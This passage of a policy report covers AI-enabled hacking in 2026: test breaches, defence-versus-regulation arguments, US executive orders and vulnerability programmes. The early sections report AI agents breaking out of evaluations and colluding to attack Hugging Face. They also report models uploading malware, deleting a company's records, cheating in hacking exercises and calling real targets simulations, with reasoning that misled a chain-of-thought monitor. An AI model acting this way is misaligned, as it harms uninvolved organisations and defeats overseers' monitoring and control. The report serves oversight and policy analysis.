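Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

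Testers therefore can't just ask a model about its conduct instead of testing it. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about cheating in hacking exercises, where models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic corrected itself on the same point. On 30 July it attributed its models' breaches mostly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. After closer study, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

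This also makes agents harder to supervise. Some monitoring programs check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of bad conduct. Anthropic found that a new monitor of this kind would have missed the breach by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that no real system was at risk. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught the behaviour.

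Astra poses the opposite problem, because in AISI's test it often suspected, correctly, that it was in a simulation. Attacking a simulated volunteer hurts nobody, so Astra's real-life figure may be lower than 29.2%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of their replay of the July incident. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also justified its actions as part of a simulation when the people were real.

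### The breaches during tests

AISI's accident was one of several that summer. In the largest, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

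Anthropic's breaches each involved a single agent. An outside partner had built the exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. In most of Anthropic's replays of that run, however, the model continued the attack.

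Irregular, the testing company, had a similar accident with OpenAI's models. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, the test was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into the real site. OpenAI says Irregular also reported related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same testing environment.

| Breach | When it happened | How it came to light | When the public learned |
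|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July |
| Three incidents with Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts | 30 July |
| A fourth, with an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR | September |
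| Irregular's test of OpenAI's models | Not stated | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July | 4 August |

The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's technical report on it. The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the September date from Reuters.

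Organisations reported breaches fairly quickly once somebody had noticed them, but noticing took much longer. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a report a week later, on the same day that OpenAI published its account of the incidents at AISI and Irregular. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident, partly because its first search had missed a group of transcripts in which the model had internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

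This suggests that the testers failed mainly by not monitoring the tests in real time, as AISI has acknowledged. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm afterwards, and it had no system designed to follow the evaluation itself.

### What developers and testers changed

AISI announced that it would control more closely which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and that its staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and checks to confirm that each exercise can be solved within its scope. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these measures and the work still to be done.

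Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include, for the first time, an exercise with no permitted solution. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

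OpenAI said in August that it would review how it approves requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, when a test must stop and how quickly testers must report an incident. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards. It called for "more carefully controlled" testing environments and planned a paper on how to run such tests, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

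METR is examining Anthropic's incidents under an agreement that gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches. AISI is also sharing its records with METR. Outside review is particularly useful here because Anthropic's first explanation was wrong and AISI is investigating an accident it caused.

### Should testers stop removing safeguards?

The argument against testing with the classifiers off is that it put people at risk who had nothing to do with the tests. At least some of the breaches would not have happened with the ordinary classifiers on. But if testers left them on, officials would know less about what a criminal could do with a stolen model or a universal jailbreak.

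Isolation would have prevented most of these accidents at a lower cost. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is convincing for Anthropic's incidents and for those at AISI and Irregular, where the agents used a connection that people had left open. It doesn't hold for the Hugging Face incident, because those agents broke out of their test environment. Testers of the most capable models have to assume that the agent will try to break out, and they need live monitoring in case it succeeds.

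A sealed test is less realistic and may be easier for a model to recognise as a test, but it can still produce clear results. In December AISI reported on "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far, which it ran with the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in every uninterrupted run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had again made a configuration mistake, which let the models start further inside the simulated network than intended. This time the mistake made the result harder to interpret but put no outsider at risk.

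The evidence therefore favours removing safeguards only in isolated facilities, and allowing internet access only when a test needs it. Conduct tests usually don't, and AISI's simulations ran without it. The expense may be hardest on small independent testers, who could struggle to build facilities that can contain the newest models. If developers then gave unrestricted models only to a few large organisations, the tests would be safer, but fewer outsiders could check the results.

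## What is the argument for defence over regulation?

A government worried about AI-assisted hacking can regulate the companies that build the models, help the owners of vulnerable systems fix flaws before attackers find them, or do both. Since 2025 the US government has demanded less of developers and more of its own cyber defenders.

### US policy from 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed EO 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It required the commerce secretary to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until officials replaced this definition with a better one. A data centre at the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 12 days at full speed to do that many.

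Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected a model's parameters from theft. They also had to report the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. But they did not need permission to release a model. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, they had to report only the tests they had chosen to run.

The same order promoted AI for defence. It gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software. It also directed officials to take steps towards making AI security guidelines compulsory for operators of critical infrastructure.

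President Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025 and told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and an order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The Action Plan also covers the use of AI in cyber defence, a new hub for threat intelligence, and continued work with developers on national security risks, according to *America's AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

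EO 14409 followed in June 2026. In the order's statement of purpose, the White House credited American leadership partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledged that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations". The order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, and prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

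| Policy | What it asks of developers | What it does for cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14110, October 2023 | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | AI pilot projects in two departments; steps towards compulsory guidelines for infrastructure |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Voluntary work with the government on security risks | AI in cyber defence; a hub for threat intelligence |
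| EO 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | Binding directives for civilian agencies; a clearinghouse for flaws; wider access to AI tools |

Each of these policies includes some work on defence, so the change is in the balance between regulation and defence. The government dropped developers' duty to report and expanded programmes for defenders, some of which are compulsory for its own agencies.

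The US government also kept using compulsion against developers. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray says that about two weeks after Trump signed EO 14409, the government caused Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models, for fear that foreign adversaries would use them against US government systems. This is a clearer case of official control than the voluntary testing framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls that framework a "de facto AI model licensing system", but no refusal under it is publicly known.

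The balance between defence and regulation may shift again. Lau and colleagues reported that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

### Five premises

The argument for putting defence ahead of rules rests on five premises, which different people have supplied:

1. The capability will spread whatever one country does. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, predicts that AI with advanced hacking skills "almost certainly will" become available worldwide.
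2. Rules bind only those who obey them. "The rules bind one side," writes Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands.
3. Defenders can use the same capability first. "The defender’s window is open now," writes Greg Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*. He is OpenAI's president.
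4. Flaws that defenders find and fix stay fixed. OpenAI's action plan depends on something like this when it speaks of turning a temporary lead into a "real and lasting cyber-defense advantage".
5. Delay costs defenders and helps rivals. David Sacks used this argument against the 90-day draft of EO 14409. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that China was "months, if not now weeks, away" from comparable AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*.

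If all five premises are true, a rule that slows the release of a model does little to stop attackers and leaves defenders less time to prepare, so governments should concentrate on getting the best models to defenders quickly. But someone can accept several of the premises without opposing regulation. OpenAI is the source of three of them and has asked for compulsory rules.

### Will the capability spread anyway?

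AISI has made the best public measurement of how fast hacking skill spreads from closed AI models to open-weight ones. It matched two open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, the better of the two, was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

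On this evidence, defenders have less than a year before anyone can download a model with capabilities that are now restricted. The security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar estimate in a joint warning on 22 June, putting the timeline at months rather than years.

The figure of four to seven months is still rough. It describes only the best open model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on the simulated networks. The closed models in the comparison also predate the jump in April 2026. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an equally skilled open model would have appeared between August and November, but AISI warns that its results do not predict this.

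Kimi K3, released in July, gives mixed evidence about the lag. It completed the simulated corporate attack only three months after Mythos Preview first did, but its score for writing exploits was less than half the leading American models' average of 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag may be short for attacks on weakly defended networks and much longer for exploits against a hardened browser.

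An open model also reduces obstacles other than lack of skill, such as cost and refusals. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the simulated corporate attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models it most resembled. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI's testers got past this by asking again.

The phrase "whatever one country does" is harder to defend. The White House's Michael Kratsios has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is good at general tasks but weak at exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so any copied data would lack the answers.

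The accusation is unproven and the explanation is conjecture. If both are right, though, a safeguard on an American model slowed the spread of the skill that officials fear most. That skill will probably spread eventually, but American decisions may affect how soon, and the argument for defence concerns a period of months.

### Do rules hold back only defenders?

Ondrejka's main evidence is Hugging Face's response to an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's security team used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours instead of days. The team had first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The team then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

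This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders at the worst moment, but weaker evidence against regulation, because the developers chose those safeguards themselves. Ondrejka wants special access for verified defenders, which a government could combine with rules for developers. He discloses that Onebrief has a commercial interest in such access. He also concedes that the controls exist because the danger is real, and that an intruder could steal a verified defender's credentials.

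He says attackers use stolen accounts, hacked systems, leaked models and foreign software. Criminals will ignore a law that forbids them to use AI for hacking. But a law that made developers guard their models and check their users could make accounts harder to steal and models less likely to leak, though it would do little about foreign software. The premise is therefore a strong argument against rules for users but only a partial one against rules for developers, and it will become stronger as foreign open-weight models improve.

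### Which defenders get a head start?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, describes the defender's window as a brief period in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". The window exists only if developers give their models' full hacking abilities to trusted defenders before open models catch up.

Developers have disagreed about how many defenders to trust with their models. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a consortium, while OpenAI offered versions of its models with fewer safeguards to vetted agencies at every level of government. OpenAI's Sasha Baker told CNN that she did not want to reserve such tools for "the Fortune 50", the largest American companies (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model*). Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives thieves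 more accounts to target.

A head start does little to help an organisation that can't act on it. Brockman says he asked an OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, partly by moving the whole site to a different host. Repairs can be this quick and easy when one person owns a simple system and an outage would harm nobody. But a hospital can't let an agent freely change the software behind its patient monitors, and it may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve any change.

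OpenAI acknowledges in its April plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities "lack the capacity to operate frontier cyber models directly". It proposes to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries. It would also make them more attractive targets, because an attacker who took over one might reach all its clients.

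The most prominent calls for action do not come from the organisations with the fewest resources. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Visa, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter calling for a global surge in defence. Many of the signatories sell security products, and none is a hospital or a water utility.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

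If attackers and defenders eventually have similar models, the outcome depends on which side gains more from them. Specialists disagree about which side that will be, and they base their views on judgement rather than measurement.

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Estonian officials and security specialists, argues that the economics have shifted against defenders. AI makes many attacks cheaper and easier to repeat, while defenders still have to act lawfully and get things right. The paper also reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours.

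Murray thinks AI benefits both sides alike, and he puts more weight on ordinary security, such as knowing which systems are exposed and installing updates quickly. He writes that using AI without these basics is like getting "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door".

Brockman expects AI to favour defenders in the long run. OpenAI is training models to write code with far fewer flaws, and he hopes these models will make formal verification practical. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never accepting a meter reading longer than eight digits. Such proofs have been too laborious for most software. OpenAI sells the tools that Brockman recommends, but his reasoning doesn't depend on which company's model a defender uses.

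These views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different periods. Attackers can immediately use AI to exploit flaws in old software. Defenders benefit from better code only as organisations replace that software, which may take a water company decades. Defenders could therefore gain more than attackers in the long run but still suffer badly in the next few years.

### A worked example of patch delay

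A patch protects only the machines where it is installed. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that some flaws also need a patch made for a particular system. Later updates can introduce new flaws, and a patch doesn't help against a stolen password. According to Brockman, the agents that attacked Hugging Face combined unknown software flaws with user credentials that had leaked onto the internet.

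The following figures are illustrative. Suppose defenders get a new closed model today and use it to look for flaws in the software that runs a water company's pumps. They need one month to find a serious flaw, two to write and test a patch, and six to install it everywhere. The repair takes nine months in total. Suppose also that attackers can't find the flaw until an open-weight model catches up, after four to seven months. The pumps are then exposed for two to five months:

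exposure = finding + fixing + installing − attackers' lag

If the result is negative, the defenders finish in time and the exposure is zero.

| Change to the example | Months to repair | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2–5 |
| Finding takes no time | 8 | 1–4 |
| Finding and fixing take no time | 6 | 0–2 |
| Installing takes three months | 6 | 0–2 |
| Installing takes one month | 4 | 0 |

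Saving a month at any stage helps equally, but installing patches takes the longest, so it offers the most time to save. Halving installation time would help as much as making discovery and repair instantaneous. This is a problem for a policy centred on giving people better models, because AI is most obviously useful for finding flaws and writing patches. Installation is slow because of old equipment, small staffs and the need to keep the water running.

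The length of exposure also depends on the lag. With the six to ten months that AISI measured for 2025, the same water company would have been exposed for zero to three months.

The example is also optimistic because attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw is once the maintainers publish it, at the end of the third month. If attackers can build an exploit within days, as the Estonian specialists warn, the slowest water companies are exposed for nearly all six months of installation. Finding and fixing flaws faster would then make this exposure start earlier but would not shorten it, unless installation also sped up.

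### What does delay cost?

The example can also show how a rule could lengthen defenders' exposure. Suppose the government reviews the model for a month before any defender receives it. If foreign developers work to their own schedule, attackers catch up on the same date as before, and the exposure grows from between two and five months to between three and six. If foreign developers mainly copy released models, the review delays them as well and the exposure doesn't change. A review that fits into the developer's own final checks adds no delay, so it doesn't lengthen the exposure in either case.

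Government action can keep tools from defenders, as the NSA's temporary loss of access to Mythos 5 showed. But defenders may also have to wait for tools even without a testing law, as the US power companies did for Mythos.

Tests of hacking skill suggest that China is months behind, not only weeks as Garbarino warned it might be. A long review could still use up much of that lead. But releasing a model quickly can also help rivals if they train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. American laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear this, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

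### Dangers that better defence doesn't remove

In all five premises, the attacker is a person with a capable model. But nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept them out, but the attack happened because OpenAI failed to contain and monitor its own agents. If governments and companies give powerful agents to thousands more defenders, there will also be more agents that could exceed their instructions.

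Victims may not notice a breach. Ondrejka points out that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not detected the breach themselves. They learned of it because Anthropic chose to search its records. A reporting law could require every developer to tell its victims.

Rules can also make defence faster. Roberto Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, proposes that governments decide in advance what a company may do when an agent runs out of control or attacks. The company could immediately suspend an agent on its own systems, block a connection or cancel a password, but it would need government approval to enter a network in another country. With the limits settled beforehand, defenders would not have to ask for permission during an attack that unfolds in seconds.

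Other rules apply to the owners of vulnerable systems. Raieste and colleagues want governments to raise basic security through "enforceable standards", and EO 14409 itself relies on binding directives to improve federal agencies' defences. In the water company example, a legal deadline for installing critical patches would shorten the longest stage. A small utility with ageing pumps and one technician would also need money, staff or new equipment to meet that deadline.

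### OpenAI's request for both

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules, including testing before release, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The blueprint that followed on 21 October combines that request with the argument for defence. It calls on governments to give defenders advanced AI and to deal with older problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. It also calls on them to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build products on them and users to secure the systems they control.

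OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. When it announced the blueprint, OpenAI listed AI systems that "act beyond their intended boundaries" among the risks, alongside malicious people. The blueprint therefore covers the danger from AI systems themselves, which the five premises leave out.

Supporters of a lighter approach can reply that each new requirement delays the tools defenders need. Ondrejka complains that American defenders already have to go through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audit, while attackers use whatever works. An evaluation before release could add to the delay, and a developer that feared penalties might tighten its safeguards and block even more legitimate investigations.

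The reply is much weaker against OpenAI's other proposals. A developer can protect its parameters from theft and report incidents without withholding a model from anyone. Lawmakers could impose these duties even if they fully accepted the argument about delay. They could also include access for verified defenders in any rule on safeguards.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this combination. It sells models to defenders, and the duties on hosting companies would also fall on firms offering cheap open-weight models that compete with its own. Those duties might still be justified, because a hosting company can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But they would not apply to anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, as Hugging Face's investigators did and as a criminal group could.

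## How is AI being used in national cyber defence?

AI models find suspected flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 suspected flaws under Project Glasswing and marked 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck. The US and British governments are using similar models on their own systems and can expect a similar backlog.

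### The stages of a repair

AI can help at every stage between an unnoticed flaw and a repaired system, though people still have to make most of the decisions. For the water company's meter program, the work might divide like this:

| Stage | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the code | Read the whole program and point to the missing length check | Choose what to scan and give the agent access |
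| Confirm the flaw | Enter an overlong reading and see whether the program crashes | Judge whether an outsider could reach the flaw and how serious it is |
| Tell the maintainer | Draft a report with steps to reproduce the crash | Read the report and keep it private until a patch is ready |
| Write and check a patch | Draft the change and try the exploit again | Make sure customers can still submit correct readings |
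| Install the patch | List the machines that run the old version | Test the patch on the company's own equipment and agree to an interruption |
| Watch for intruders meanwhile | Sort through logs and flag unusual activity | Decide whether to take a service offline |

Confirming flaws is slow even for a company with plenty of computing power. On 8 October Anthropic reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which it had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). An agent can show that an input crashes a program, but someone who knows how the program is used may have to judge whether an attacker could send that input.

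In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems found and patched software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, so they could count the successes reliably. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The contest did not test whether maintainers would accept the patches or whether organisations such as hospitals would install them.

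Organisations are slow to install fixes even for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which CISA lists in a public catalogue. They fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. The figures come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA had already published these flaws, so organisations didn't need AI to discover them.

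### How much has Project Glasswing repaired?

About 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview in the first weeks of Glasswing. By early June they had reported more than 10,000 findings from scans of their own code, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including security firms, open-source providers and the US government. Each new member has to pass a security check, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it planned to use Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing, to widen access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards.

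Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found and what became of them. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity compared two versions of it:

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity calls this a "staggering failure", but dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 findings makes the project look worse than it is, because maintainers cannot be expected to fix flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported. Of the 7,349 public entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers without recording a fix, had marked 217 as fixed, and had not yet reported 193. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

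The true share of reported flaws that have been fixed is probably higher. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, and some of the duplicates may be flaws that somebody else found and repaired first. But even if maintainers had fixed twice as many flaws as the ledger records, more than 90% of those reported to them would still be open. The ledger may also leave out repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own private code, since they have no duty to announce them.

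The share of findings that are real is also in dispute. Anthropic claims it is 94.2%, up from 90.8% when the ledger began. Garrity doubts this because duplicates and withdrawals have grown over the same period. The withdrawals are a fair reason for doubt, but the duplicates don't contradict the claim, because a duplicate can still be a real flaw.

The results from curl are harder to reconcile with it. By early November, its maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 (about three-quarters) and confirming six as low in severity. Years of auditing have probably removed most of curl's easier-to-find flaws, which would raise the share of false alarms, so the share may be lower in other projects. The 94.2% may also not apply to these reports, because they came through a newer Anthropic service that leaves much of the checking to maintainers.

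Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that Garrity traced. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but an effective defensive programme would produce the same result, because defenders would fix flaws before attackers found them.

None of these counts shows how many users have installed the patches.

### What Section 2 of EO 14409 requires

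Section 2 of the June order, the part on defence, sets short deadlines:

| Duty | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending national security and military systems | A committee on national security systems; the Secretary of War | 2 July 2026 |
| Issue directives and guidance on defending civilian federal systems, expanding AI-enabled defensive tools and widening access to them | CISA | 2 July |
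| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | The Treasury | 2 July |
| Determine whether existing grants could support AI that detects vulnerabilities | The White House budget office | 2 July |
| Expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | The federal personnel office | 1 August |

CISA acted first. On 10 June it issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that tells civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws sooner and allows them to leave minor ones for later. An agency has to ask four questions about each flaw:

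- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- Would the exploit give the attacker control of the system?

According to CyberScoop, the agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that meeting three criteria is enough to trigger the three-day deadline. The difference could matter a great deal, because a newly discovered flaw in a public website might meet every criterion except known exploitation. The point of using AI for defence is to repair such flaws before anyone exploits them.

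Federal patching deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks. CISA expects agencies to find time for faster repairs by postponing others. It calculated that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws would need repair within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next routine upgrade. Postponing repairs in this way is a sensible use of limited staff, though a single agency is a small sample. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep to a three-day deadline.

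CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the new timelines, so it is too early to judge whether Beardsley was right. Agencies have already faced similar urgency. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away for addressing flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The order came during a worldwide effort to repair the flaws.

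The directive binds only federal agencies. CISA encourages private companies to follow it, but a water company can ignore it.

### The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

Without coordination, ten organisations might scan the same open-source program, find the same flaw and send its maintainer ten reports. The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to prevent this.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, but Gold Eagle may have started earlier, since officials said it was already receiving and ranking reports. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Officials worked with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on a platform where outsiders can report flaws that AI has found. Gold Eagle also uses closed models,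 including Mythos, to look for flaws itself, a White House official said in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle relies on the government's existing authorities and resources. It did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or helped to patch, and no later figures appear to be public. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would be useful because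 most organisations have more flaws than they can fix.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, and says the administration had not explained at launch how it would protect sensitive data or work with CISA's existing programmes. Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia objected in June that relying on voluntary cooperation would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that Trump's AI order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

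A company may hesitate to take part because a list of its unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. Banks have another worry, because the Treasury had already promised to keep the results of their security scans private and away from their regulators, whereas Gold Eagle exists to share findings across the government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned in American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* against sharing sensitive flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". His concern is reasonable because the Pentagon takes part in Gold Eagle and includes the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Clear written limits on who sees the data and how they may use it would probably bring in more companies than further promises about speed.

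Companies can also send their findings elsewhere. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, covers new federal, state and private schemes. If these schemes don't exchange reports, the maintainer could still receive ten reports of the same flaw.

### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

The order directs CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools. The tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order does not guarantee these organisations money, staff or a model.

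A small organisation may get little from a frontier model. If a local utility's only technician scans its software and the model reports 200 suspected flaws, the technician has to check them all. A short list of confirmed flaws, with a tested patch for each, would be more useful. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew that it was a "huge, open question" how much people with fewer resources would benefit.

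Banks have asked for something similar. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said the order would succeed only if organisations of all sizes got timely, usable intelligence, effective tools and practical ways to coordinate a response. ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026) reports that he thought the clearinghouse could turn the findings of advanced AI into protection for everyone. Gold Eagle may therefore matter more to a small bank than access to Mythos.

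The order's provision on grants requires the budget office only to determine whether existing programmes have money that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". The office could comply without awarding any grants. Any money would also go towards finding flaws, and AI already finds them faster than people can handle them. Grants for installing patches or replacing old equipment would address a more serious shortage.

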